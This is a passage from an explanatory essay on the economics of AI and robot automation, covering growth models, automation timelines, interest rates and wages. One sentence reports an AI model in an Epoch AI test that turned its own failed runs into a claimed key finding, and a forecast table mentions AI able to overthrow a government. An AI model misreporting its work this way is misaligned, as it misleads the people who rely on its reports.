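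Some kinds of regulation would prevent yearly doubling, although Moorhouse's notes on his interview with Binder describe it as a result that holds even under heavy regulation. A five-year wait for permission to build power plants would rule out yearly doubling, however good the robots were, while safety rules that make factories 20% more expensive would hardly matter. Regulation is probably the most effective way to slow an industrial explosion, and also the hardest to predict, because it depends on what people decide they want.

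### How output can double while GDP grows slowly

When machines make a product much cheaper, people usually spend less on it in total, even if they buy more of it. They spend more of their money on things that still need human work, such as childcare and live music. Those services also become more expensive, because employers have to pay enough to keep workers from taking other jobs. Economists call this cost disease, or the Baumol effect.

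Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all products, weighted by their shares of spending, so a product that gets very cheap has less effect on GDP growth, however fast its production grows. Suppose people spend 20% of their money on goods and 80% on human services, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. Robots double the quantity of goods every year, while the quantity of services stays the same.

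| Year | Goods produced | Goods' share of spending | GDP | GDP growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 11% | 1.11 | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 6% | 1.18 | 6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3% | 1.21 | 3% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.8% | 1.24 | 0.8% |

After five years, factories make 32 times as many goods, but GDP is only 24% higher and has almost stopped growing. Clancy expects something similar in industries that AI automates completely, which may progress explosively and then shrink to a small share of GDP.

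The example assumes that people consume everything the economy produces. GDP also includes new machines and factories, and an economy in an industrial explosion would build a lot of them. If half of all spending consistently went to machinery, and the quantity bought doubled every year, this alone would raise GDP by about 40% a year. GDP would therefore grow slowly only if investment were modest or machinery prices fell faster than investors increased their purchases.

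Trammell and Korinek consider an intermediate case, in which machines replace workers only in making capital goods. If capital has a weight of one-third in making consumer goods, consumption grows a third as fast as capital. If capital grew at a rate of 0.6 a year, consumption would grow at a rate of 0.2 a year and double every three and a half years. If labor were harder to replace than this case assumes, consumption would eventually grow only as fast as people became more productive.

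Robots could also provide many services, including cooking, cleaning and driving. Cost disease would then affect only the services for which customers insist on a person. Trammell and Korinek suggest these might include childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. Nobody knows what share of their income people would spend on these services if everything else were cheap.

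Binder avoids the problem by counting physical output. He argues that military power, human employment and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds rather than on the price of its output. He is right about those outcomes, and a forecast of 3% GDP growth would not contradict a yearly doubling of steel and electricity. Physical output and GDP are both flawed measures of how much better off people feel, but GDP at least reflects how little a parent looking for a babysitter gains from 32 times as many machine tools.

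## Estimating when cognitive and physical work could be automated

The doubling times in the earlier sections start from when machines can do every task in production, so converting them into calendar dates requires estimating when that will happen. Such estimates often start with the computing used to build and run AI, because models trained with more computing can do more tasks. Automating physical work needs a separate estimate because it also depends on robots.

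### From investment to automated tasks

*GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, links investment in computing to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to output and further investment. Its central measure of the pace of automation comes from Davidson's 2023 computing-based model.

The first step converts money into computing. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when the model came out, cost about $30,000 and performed about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁸ calculations a year. Software matters too. Better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given level of performance every 9 to 16 months, and GATE counts this as an increase in "effective compute":

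yearly change in effective compute = software gains on all chips + new chips − worn-out chips.

About 30% of chips go out of use each year. Rapid expansion costs disproportionately more, to represent shortages in the chip supply chain.

A planner then divides the computing between training new models and running existing ones. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing used to run models determines how many "digital workers" can do them. Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training. Up to a limit, using 10 to 100 times as much computing on a task has about the same effect as ten times as much training.

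The share of tasks AI can do depends mainly on two settings. One is the training needed to automate everything. The other is the FLOP gap, the number of tenfold increases in training between the point where automation takes off and the point where it is complete. (A FLOP is a single calculation.) Between those points,

share automated = starting share + (1 − starting share) × tenfold increases so far / FLOP gap.

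If AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and the gap is five tenfold increases, each increase adds 18 percentage points. After two, AI can do 46% of tasks.

Finally, human and digital workers produce output together with ordinary capital and a fixed resource such as land. Tasks limit each other, as in the earlier task model. The planner decides how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital, and the cycle repeats.

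### What GATE predicts

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. For growth to reach 30% a year, AI must be able to do 50–70% of tasks. The default run gives growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

This result arises partly because the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and more than 60 times what the five largest American technology firms spent on capital that year. The default run therefore starts with far more computing than was actually bought, and its dates were already too early when Epoch AI published them.

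Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by adding three obstacles. Investors see only a tenth of the benefit of research, they think there is an even chance that AI will never get beyond 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. The planner also invests about 15% of world output in AI at the start, as before, so the obstacles don't correct the model's timing.

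The growth rates depend on both how much work has been automated and how fast automation proceeds. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. At that value, if the supply of AI for 30% of tasks were unlimited and all displaced workers moved to the other tasks, the effective supply of labor could rise at most 2.5-fold. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, the limit would be 1.7-fold. Growth of 20% a year could therefore last only a few years unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

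When Epoch AI announced its *GATE* model (2025), it said that even conservative settings provide enough computing to automate most tasks within two decades. This result follows partly from the model's assumption that enough computing will eventually automate any task. The model also leaves out shortages of training data. In its user guide, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, which differ from its own expectations, and recommends the model mainly for studying how its parts interact.

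Other growth models give much lower figures. RAND, an American research institute, compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth was an average of 3.8 percentage points higher in the second.

### A rough date from current trends

GATE's formula gives more useful dates when actual computing trends replace the planner's investment. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The software trend multiplies that annual growth by another 1.7 to 2.5. If the computing used for training grows in proportion to capacity, effective training compute rises 4.2- to 6.4-fold a year, and each tenfold increase takes 1.2 to 1.6 years.

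| FLOP gap | Years from takeoff to full automation, slower software progress | Faster software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 11.2 | 8.7 |

Nobody knows how much computing power is needed to train AI for full automation. If the requirement is a thousand times higher than a forecaster assumes, full automation would arrive only about four or five years later than forecast, provided that computing power for training keeps growing as fast as it does now.

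Spending on computing probably can't grow fast enough to sustain the trend for long. Forethought estimates that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so spending has to grow 1.8-fold a year. Forecasters expected the five firms to spend about $760 billion in 2026. At that growth rate, their spending would reach $10 trillion, a tenth of world output, in about four and a half years. If spending then stopped growing, each further tenfold increase would take 1.8 to 2.7 years. A FLOP gap of five would take seven to ten years to cross instead of six to eight, unless partial automation had already made the economy much larger.

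The formula also treats each task as either automatable or not, but progress seems more gradual. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) had workers make more than 17,000 evaluations of AI on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. AI improved across a wide range of tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on small groups of tasks. A single automation date for each task is therefore somewhat artificial, since people may spend years checking and correcting AI's work before it can do the task unsupervised.

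### Why physical work is likely to come later

GATE doesn't distinguish cognitive from physical tasks. It assumes that AI without a body can eventually do everything, so its dates apply at best to work at a computer.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect physical work to be automated later than cognitive work. Office work leaves documents, meeting notes and screen recordings that AI can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. Forethought also thinks robot hardware improves more slowly, doubling in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. And once developers have trained a model, they can run millions of copies at once, but manufacturing humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design.

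These arguments support two delays, one in learning to control robots and one in building them. The first could be short. People already operate some robots remotely, using cameras and hand controls, and that is a remote job. An AI that could do every remote job could therefore operate a robot as well as a person can through the same controls.

This counterargument is logically sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. A person operating a robot remotely is often slower and clumsier than one doing the work by hand, partly because the robot gives them little sense of touch. An AI that matched remote operators would therefore automate parcel sorting much sooner than the repair of a chip factory's machines. People also use "remote work" to mean writing, programming and analysis, and an AI could master all of those without being able to control a robot's hand.

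How quickly AI learns may matter more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, expects automated AI research to remove most of AI's current limitations, including the need for so much data. If that happens, a few thousand robots might provide enough experience for an AI to learn most physical jobs. Manufacturing would still cause a delay, because software can't supply the missing gears and factories. Physical automation therefore seems likely to come several years after cognitive automation, even if robot control turns out to be easy.

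### AI directing human workers

During that gap, AI could manage people who do physical work. Forethought imagines workers wearing phones or other sensors, so that AI can watch what they do and give them advice in real time. It could also reorganize whole factories and coordinate large construction projects. Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

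- Better workers: a factor of 2, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better-run firms: a factor of 3, the gap between top firms and average ones.
- More manual workers: a factor of 2, as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

Together these make 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The calculation leaves out the equipment workers use. If the number of workers doubles and each becomes twice as productive, there is four times as much labor. But if the amount of equipment stays the same and labor has its usual weight of two-thirds in production, output rises only 2.5-fold.

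The factor of 3 for better management also looks high, given that the gap between top and average plants in Binder's data is 50% and he expects AI to close only a third of it.

| Assumptions | Output, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| Forethought's three factors | 12 |
| The same, with today's equipment | 7.6 |
| Average plants also gain only 50% from better management | 3.8 |
| AI closes only a third of that 50% gap | 2.9 |

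Even the estimate of 2.9 relies on the assumption that advice could make an average worker as good as the best. Some of the difference between them comes from strength, dexterity and years of practice, which an earpiece can't provide. If the best workers produced 1.75 times the average and AI closed half that gap, the estimate would fall from 2.9 to 2.3.

Electricity could be the first limit, because running American power plants at full capacity would yield only about a third more energy. A gain of two to four times is still one or two doublings, and some of it could come before robots are ready. But the gain would require new equipment and power plants, so it could take years. It would also happen only once, because the number of people can't grow the way the number of machines can.

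### What AI and robots could do in late 2026

AI is much closer to doing office work than it was a year ago, but it still can't take over most jobs. Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees.

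A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is automated, because every one of those outputs would have needed revision or been sent straight back to its author. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the tested models. But Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

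The November round included newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for employees.

Paid freelance work is a broader test. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. The best success rate among AI agents rose from 2.5% of projects when the test began to 16.1% eight months later, according to The Decoder. If the odds of success kept rising at that rate, AI would succeed on about 59% of projects after another eight months and more than 90% eight months after that.

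Two measurements are weak support for such a projection, and freelance projects are easier to hand over to AI than whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two similar tests are well defined and mostly self-contained. High scores would therefore not show that AI could do all the work of a profession.

A newer test, ORGWorld, comes closer to that by simulating nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the AI has to follow an organization's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the other 16 models stayed below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The large differences between models suggest that the best ones are improving quickly at this kind of work.

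In a July 2026 Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said AI already did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

Robots are at a much earlier stage. Humanoids in factories are still less efficient than people, and many robots need a remote operator. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who usually expects slower progress than others in the field, predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Robots that could repair unfamiliar machines without a remote operator would be much stronger evidence that full automation is near, because that work is far harder than folding laundry.

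### The spread of forecasts

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published several discussions of when AI might overtake people. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* is a joint interview with Erdil and Kokotajlo, and *Paul Christiano* is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel defended his own forecast. The table also includes results from Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

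| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government, if nothing slows development | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Researchers in 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
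| Researchers in 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

The last two rows describe almost the same event, but their dates are 69 years apart, so the wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the evidence behind it. The survey predates most of the progress described above, so its dates are probably too late. It still shows how reluctant many experts were to predict that entire occupations would disappear.

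Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself quickly without more chips. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find much better algorithms, which would help them find even better ones. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is weak and puts the chance of such a runaway process in the next three years at 10–20%. If Kokotajlo is right, software would improve far faster than the trend used in the FLOP gap calculation. Cognitive automation could then be complete within a year or two, though robots would still take time to build.

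Erdil also started the GATE project and built its first prototype. His median is 2040, while the model shows explosive growth in 2027. This difference is a good reason not to treat GATE's default dates as a forecast.

If full automation came in 2040 and the first doubling took five to eight years, American physical output would complete that doubling between 2045 and 2048. If AI could do all cognitive work by 2030 and robots could do all physical work five years later, the doubling would be complete between 2040 and 2043.

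Forecasts of economic growth vary even more. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1% to 30%. The low estimates mostly assume limited automation, which is hard to reconcile with the latest tests of AI on office work. The highest require physical work to be automated within a few years of office work.

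### What interest rates would show

Financial markets offer another way to judge these dates. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to test whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. Fear of a catastrophe also discourages saving and so raises rates.

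The saving model used earlier for the robot economy can be turned around to give the interest rate:

real interest rate = ρ + η × growth of consumption.

With a discount rate ρ of 1% and an η of 1.35, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3.7%, and growth of 30% implies 41.5%. If growth might jump from 2% to 30% after five years, the yearly rate on a ten-year bond would depend on how likely investors think the jump is.

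| Chance of explosive growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 22.6% |

A 10% chance of a boom has a small effect because a bond is worth most to investors if the boom never comes. If it does come, they will be rich and hardly need the money.

During 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2% a year above inflation. That is below even the first row, so the formula's levels are unreliable and changes are more informative. An even chance of explosive growth within five years should have raised rates by more than five percentage points, and no such rise had occurred. A 10% chance would have added less than one point, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. Bond yields were therefore evidence against the shortest forecasts but compatible with a median of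 2040.

Investors could also expect explosive growth without expecting to share in it. Someone who thinks AI will take their job has a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. Betting on higher rates is difficult because a trader who correctly predicts high rates in 2035 may lose money every year until then. Rising rates wouldn't be clear evidence that investors expect explosive growth either, since heavy borrowing to build data centers can raise rates even if lenders expect ordinary growth.

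## Working out wages and employment

If a robot can do a whole job and any employer can rent one, nobody will pay a person more than the robot costs for the same work. That cost depends on the interest rate, which depends on how fast the economy can double, so a doubling time implies a ceiling on pay. It is much less certain that wages would fall to this ceiling, because robots will be scarce at first and some work may always need people.

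### The ceiling that robots set on wages

As with other machines, a robot's yearly cost is its price times the sum of the interest rate and depreciation, a formula that Caselli and Manning (2017) also use in *Robot Arithmetic*. For a robot that works as fast as a person, this gives

wage ceiling = robot price × (interest rate + depreciation) / hours worked per year + energy + computing.

Suppose a robot costs $30,000, works all 8,760 hours of the year and loses 20% of its value annually. At 5% interest, its body costs $7,500 a year, or $0.86 an hour. At 60% interest, it costs $24,000 a year, or $2.74 an hour. If the robot stood idle half the time, both hourly figures would double.

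Computing and electricity add to this. Binder estimates that each robot needs $14,000 of computing equipment. If 30% of chips go out of use each year, computing adds $0.56 an hour at the low interest rate and $1.44 at the high one. The robot and its share of a server draw about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs $0.14 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The ceiling is then $1.56 an hour at the low rate and $4.32 at the high one, far below the $30 wage Binder used to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself.

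### Why faster growth raises the ceiling

Nobody would lend money at 5% if they could build factories that return 60%. Trammell and Korinek point out that the interest rate therefore has to match the return on capital that reproduces itself. This return equals the maximum growth rate, even if people consume much of the output and the economy grows more slowly. An economy that could double in one year by reinvesting everything would have an interest rate of about 69%.

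The next table converts doubling times into ceilings on hourly wages, including the cost of computing and electricity. The last column is for a robot closer to today's, which costs $100,000 and takes two hours to do what a person does in one.

| Doubling time with everything reinvested | Interest rate | $30,000 robot, as fast as a person | $100,000 robot, half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.5% | $1.48 | $6.71 |
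| 5 years | 14% | $2.00 | $9.41 |
| 2 years | 35% | $3.05 | $14.83 |
| 1 year | 69% | $4.79 | $23.85 |

Faster growth raises the ceiling because it makes tying up money in a robot more expensive. But this assumes a fixed robot price, and robots should get cheaper. Raising interest from 5% to 60% makes the robot's body 3.2 times as expensive per hour. A price fall of 40% a year, the recent rate in the Goldman Sachs estimate that Forethought cites, would cancel that increase in a little over two years. While prices are falling, owners also lose resale value, which keeps the hourly cost higher. At 5% interest, a 40% yearly fall would raise the cost of the body from $0.86 to about $2.23 an hour.

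The computing estimate affects the wage ceiling even more. If a robot needed a hundred times as much computing, the ceiling would be about $61 an hour at 5% interest. Robots would then threaten few wages, so a low ceiling depends on cheap AI as much as on cheap motors.

These ceilings are in dollars, but workers care about what their pay can buy. If robots and consumer goods both became 90% cheaper, the ceiling would fall by 90% in dollars but stay the same in goods. It would fall in real terms only if robots became cheaper faster than food, housing and other things people buy. The economist Philip Trammell makes a similar point about the fear that a robot could do someone's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. In a fully automated economy, that kilowatt-hour could produce a lot of valuable goods, so it might be expensive.

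### Having a job and earning a living

Some economists reply that people will always find work because of comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse than a robot at everything is further behind at some tasks than at others, and both sides gain when each does the tasks it is relatively best at.

Suppose a robot costs $4 an hour and can pack 40 boxes or sort 100 parcels in that time, while a person can pack 10 boxes or sort 50 parcels. The person should sort parcels, because they are half as productive as the robot at sorting but only a quarter as productive at packing. Since robots sort parcels for four cents each, an employer will still hire the person, but for at most $2 an hour, half the robot's hourly cost.

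For this reason, Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not a decent wage. Employment figures could therefore mislead in both directions. In a country without a minimum wage, nearly everyone might have a job at very low pay. With a minimum of $7.25 an hour, the US federal level, employers would replace the parcel sorter with robots. Some people would also stop working because they had other income, which would be much less worrying than losing a job they depended on.

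### When new machines raise average wages

For two centuries, machines have replaced workers at particular tasks while average wages rose. Caselli and Manning show that this is what standard economics predicts under three main assumptions:

- Doubling all inputs doubles output.
- Competition keeps prices equal to costs.
- The interest rate stays constant.

In their model, better technology then raises the average real wage as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. If machines are no more expensive and the interest rate hasn't changed, the owners of existing capital can't take the extra output, so it goes to workers. Some groups of workers may still lose, unless people can move freely between occupations.

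The assumption about interest is the one a robot economy would break. For small changes, with a single kind of good, their model implies

change in total wages = extra output from the technology − capital × rise in the interest rate.

Suppose new technology adds $5 to the yearly output of an economy that produces $100 a year and has capital worth $300. If the interest rate doesn't change, workers gain the whole $5. If it rises by one percentage point, the owners of capital gain $3 and workers gain $2. If it rises by two points, the owners gain $6 and workers lose $1.

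Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology would raise interest rates, but self-reproducing factories would be a strong one. They also acknowledge that robots equivalent to people would undermine their analysis, since labor would no longer be in fixed supply. The published version, *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019), concludes that technology is "unlikely" to lower the wages of all workers. That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary automation but has little bearing on an economy that doubles every year or two.

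Higher interest rates can lower wages even in jobs that no robot can do. A carpenter with a van and power tools earns more than one with a hand saw. If investors can earn 60% from robot factories, they will lend money for vans and tools only at a similar return. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, wages fall because capital moves away from equipment that makes people productive. With capital's usual weight of one-third in production, the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost of using equipment. If interest rises from 5% to 60% and equipment loses 8% of its value a year, that cost rises about fivefold and the wage falls by 56%, for example from $30 to about $13.

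Better technology for human workers could prevent this. In the same example, wages keep rising if people's productivity improves more than half as fast as the robots' does. Nobody knows which would improve faster, though developers would have a strong incentive to work on the robots because robots, unlike people, can grow in number.

### Restrepo's case that total wages would not fall

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work through machines they control, and that computing power keeps growing but is never free. A person who does a job saves the computing it would otherwise take, so the wage cannot exceed the value of that computing. This is the same idea as the robot-cost ceiling, with computing in place of robots.

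Some work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo expects machines to take over this work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Other work, perhaps including hospitality, crafts and live performance, isn't essential for growth, and people might keep doing it because the computing needed to automate it would be more valuable elsewhere. These jobs could be stable, but their pay would be limited, because employers would automate the work if wages exceeded the cost of the computing needed to do it.

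Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. If some of them moved to a zone without AI, they could carry on producing as they do today. A competitive economy therefore has to pay them, on average, at least what they would earn there.

This argument works only if nothing but computing and human skill is scarce. Restrepo accepts that it fails if the people in the zone have to compete with the automated economy for land or energy. The proof also models today's economy without machines or buildings. Real workers would need to rent these for their zone at the outside economy's interest rates, so the carpenter's problem would return. Even if total wages held steady, many people could lose most of their pay, because the total includes the wages of people whose skills become more valuable.

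How gradually automation replaces human work depends on what limits it. If computing is scarce, employers automate each kind of work slowly, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful but the algorithms aren't good enough yet, a breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work almost at once. Workers who can still move to another task may gain or lose, but when AI takes over the last task a group can do, that group's wages drop suddenly.

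### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a version of the task model to follow wages over time. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that people still do. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. Wages rise as long as the economy builds enough capital to keep labor scarce.

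They simulate four scenarios, starting from an economy in which machines do 61% of tasks.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year, with output |
| Full automation in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Rapid automation of many tasks, with some that machines can't do | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

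After full automation, output grows by 18% a year, doubling in just under four years. Under the paper's formulas and settings, the wage settles at about a third of its starting level.

That final level is the least reliable result. Trammell objects that the calculation changes how easily machines can replace people while keeping another setting fixed for no particular reason, and that another equally reasonable choice could give a much higher wage. Trammell and Korinek's later review accepts this point, which matters because Korinek is an author of both papers. The simulation is good evidence that wages could rise for a long time and then fall, but not that they would fall by two-thirds.

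The model's results for incomplete automation are more useful. If people always have some tasks left, the long-run growth of wages depends on how quickly machines take over the rest. With the paper's settings, the formulas give these rates:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall |

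The 18% limit is the long-run growth rate of capital, so a shorter doubling time would help workers as long as some work still needed them. The economy could more quickly build the machines that complement them. If capital doubled every 2.2 years, the limit would be about 32%.

Governments could also slow automation on purpose. When Korinek and Suh add a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible, the planner starts slowing automation in year 14 of the 20-year scenario. Wages then keep growing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Few governments would accept that loss for long, especially if rival countries kept automating.

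### Scarce land and equipment

Scarce land, energy and minerals could lower wages even if capital were plentiful. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a 10% weight in production, wages peak after about ten years in the scenario where they otherwise rise forever. Barnett considers this scarcity decisive in the long run, since technology can't keep improving indefinitely. He puts the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

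Land scarcity alone would probably lower wages too slowly to produce the first of those outcomes. If land has a weight of 5%, robots replace people perfectly and everything except land increases a thousandfold, the wage falls by only 29%. That increase would take ten doublings, or 22 years at 2.2 years each, and better technology could easily offset the fall in wages.

Barnett's other reason, which is more relevant to the next 20 years, is that AI workers could multiply faster than the factories, roads and tools they need. If the effective workforce became eight times as large while the amount of equipment stayed the same, wages would halve, assuming the usual weight of one-third for capital. They would recover if equipment also increased eightfold. An industrial explosion would end such a shortage sooner, but construction delays could still make it last for years.

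The models disagree about wages mainly because they make different assumptions about what is scarce.

| Model | What machines can do | What else is scarce | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caselli and Manning | Some work | Labor, with a constant interest rate | Rises |
| Restrepo | All work | Computing and human skill | At least as high as before |
| Korinek and Suh | All work, within 5 or 20 years | Capital during the transition | Rises, then collapses |
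| Barnett | All work | Land and energy | Falls in the long run |

A robot economy would have features of all four cases. It would start with scarce labor and expensive computing, then run short of equipment, and run short of land or energy only after many doublings. Average wages could rise and fall more than once along the way.

### How wages could stay above the ceiling

During the first years of full automation, there wouldn't be enough robots to replace everyone. Binder expects investors to outbid other employers for construction workers, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Korinek and Suh find a similar effect for computing. While the equipment to automate a task is scarce, it earns a very high return, and people doing the same task earn well too. Their wages then fall as more equipment arrives, until machines have taken over the task completely. After that,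 wages can rise again if people have other work to go to.

The building boom would help electricians more than accountants. If AI automated office work first, many former office workers would look for physical jobs. Doubling the number of manual workers without adding equipment would lower their wages by about a fifth. For manual wages to rise, demand for construction would have to outweigh this drop, and former office workers would need time to learn the work.

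Tasks that machines can't do are a more lasting source of high pay, but mainly for the people who can do them. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in the most complex task they can perform, and automation divides them into a shrinking group with rising wages and a growing group who earn no more than it would cost to have a machine do their work. The average wage wouldn't show this division. If 5% of workers earned 20 times today's average wage and the rest earned a tenth of it, the average would rise by 9.5%.

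The robot-cost ceiling also wouldn't apply to services that customers insist on getting from a person. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after engines replaced them for most purposes. But that spending supports far fewer horses than before, which suggests that demand for human services could last while employing far fewer people.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch would protect many jobs, because parents wouldn't keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor just because it lacked empathy. That is convincing for medicine, where people mainly want a result, but less so for football, where people want to watch human players. Even a small preference for people could support high wages in a much richer economy. If output grew a hundredfold and buyers spent only 5% of their income on services performed by people, workers would receive more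 than seven times what they earn in total today. Whether buyers would spend that much depends on future tastes, which growth models can't predict.

### Wages and labor's share of income

Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls, because total wages equal that share times output. Labor's share is now about two-thirds, so if output grew a hundredfold while the share fell to 1%, average pay would still rise by half. If the share fell to 0.5% instead, average pay would fall by a quarter.

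Each doubling of output halves the share of income that workers need to keep their pay unchanged. After ten doublings, 0.065% would be enough. This is why models of full automation can differ in their wage predictions even though nearly all of them predict that labor's share would approach zero.

In Restrepo's model, labor's share would be no more than half once the world's computers matched the combined computing power of human brains, and it would fall quickly after that. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, eight billion people perform about 8,000 times as many as all the world's computers could in 2023, by the estimate Restrepo uses. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, computers would catch up in about ten years, or about 17 with his highest estimate for the brain.

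### What industrial robots did to jobs and pay

The best-known evidence comes from *Robots and Jobs*, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Places that specialized in industries such as car making were more exposed to robots. To make sure local conditions weren't driving the results, they measured each industry's exposure by how quickly European companies in the same industry had adopted robots.

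Employment and wages grew more slowly in the areas exposed to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced wages by 0.42% and the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, or about three jobs per robot. These estimates allow for the benefits that other areas got from cheaper goods.

Studies of other countries found less harm. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points to yearly growth in labor productivity without significantly reducing total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth and colleagues, 2021) found that new service jobs in Germany offset the job losses in manufacturing.

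These results can all be correct. German workers may have had better opportunities to retrain or stay with their employers, and comparing industries measures something different from comparing towns. The studies agree more closely that some workers lose even when total employment doesn't fall. Research described in Naked Capitalism's *Robots and Wage Polarisation* (2024) found that robots lowered the relative pay of workers in middle-wage occupations. This contributed to a 6.4% increase in the ratio of 90th-percentile wages to median wages.

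### Early evidence on AI

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow employment in jobs that AI can partly do, such as programming and customer service. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to less exposed ones after generative AI became widespread. The comparison controls for changes that affected a whole company, such as a general hiring freeze. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little.

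In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Their estimates ruled out average changes larger than 1%, even though many employers encouraged chatbot use. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks, and an average over all ages could easily miss a fall in entry-level hiring. The American result is therefore the more useful warning, though it covers only one age group and may partly reflect other changes in those occupations.

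Trammell and Korinek cite studies in which AI helped weaker performers catch up in programming, customer service and writing, and others in which it widened the gap between stronger and weaker performers, including among entrepreneurs in developing countries. These studies don't show what happens to pay once AI can do the work without the worker.

### Why past automation may be a poor guide

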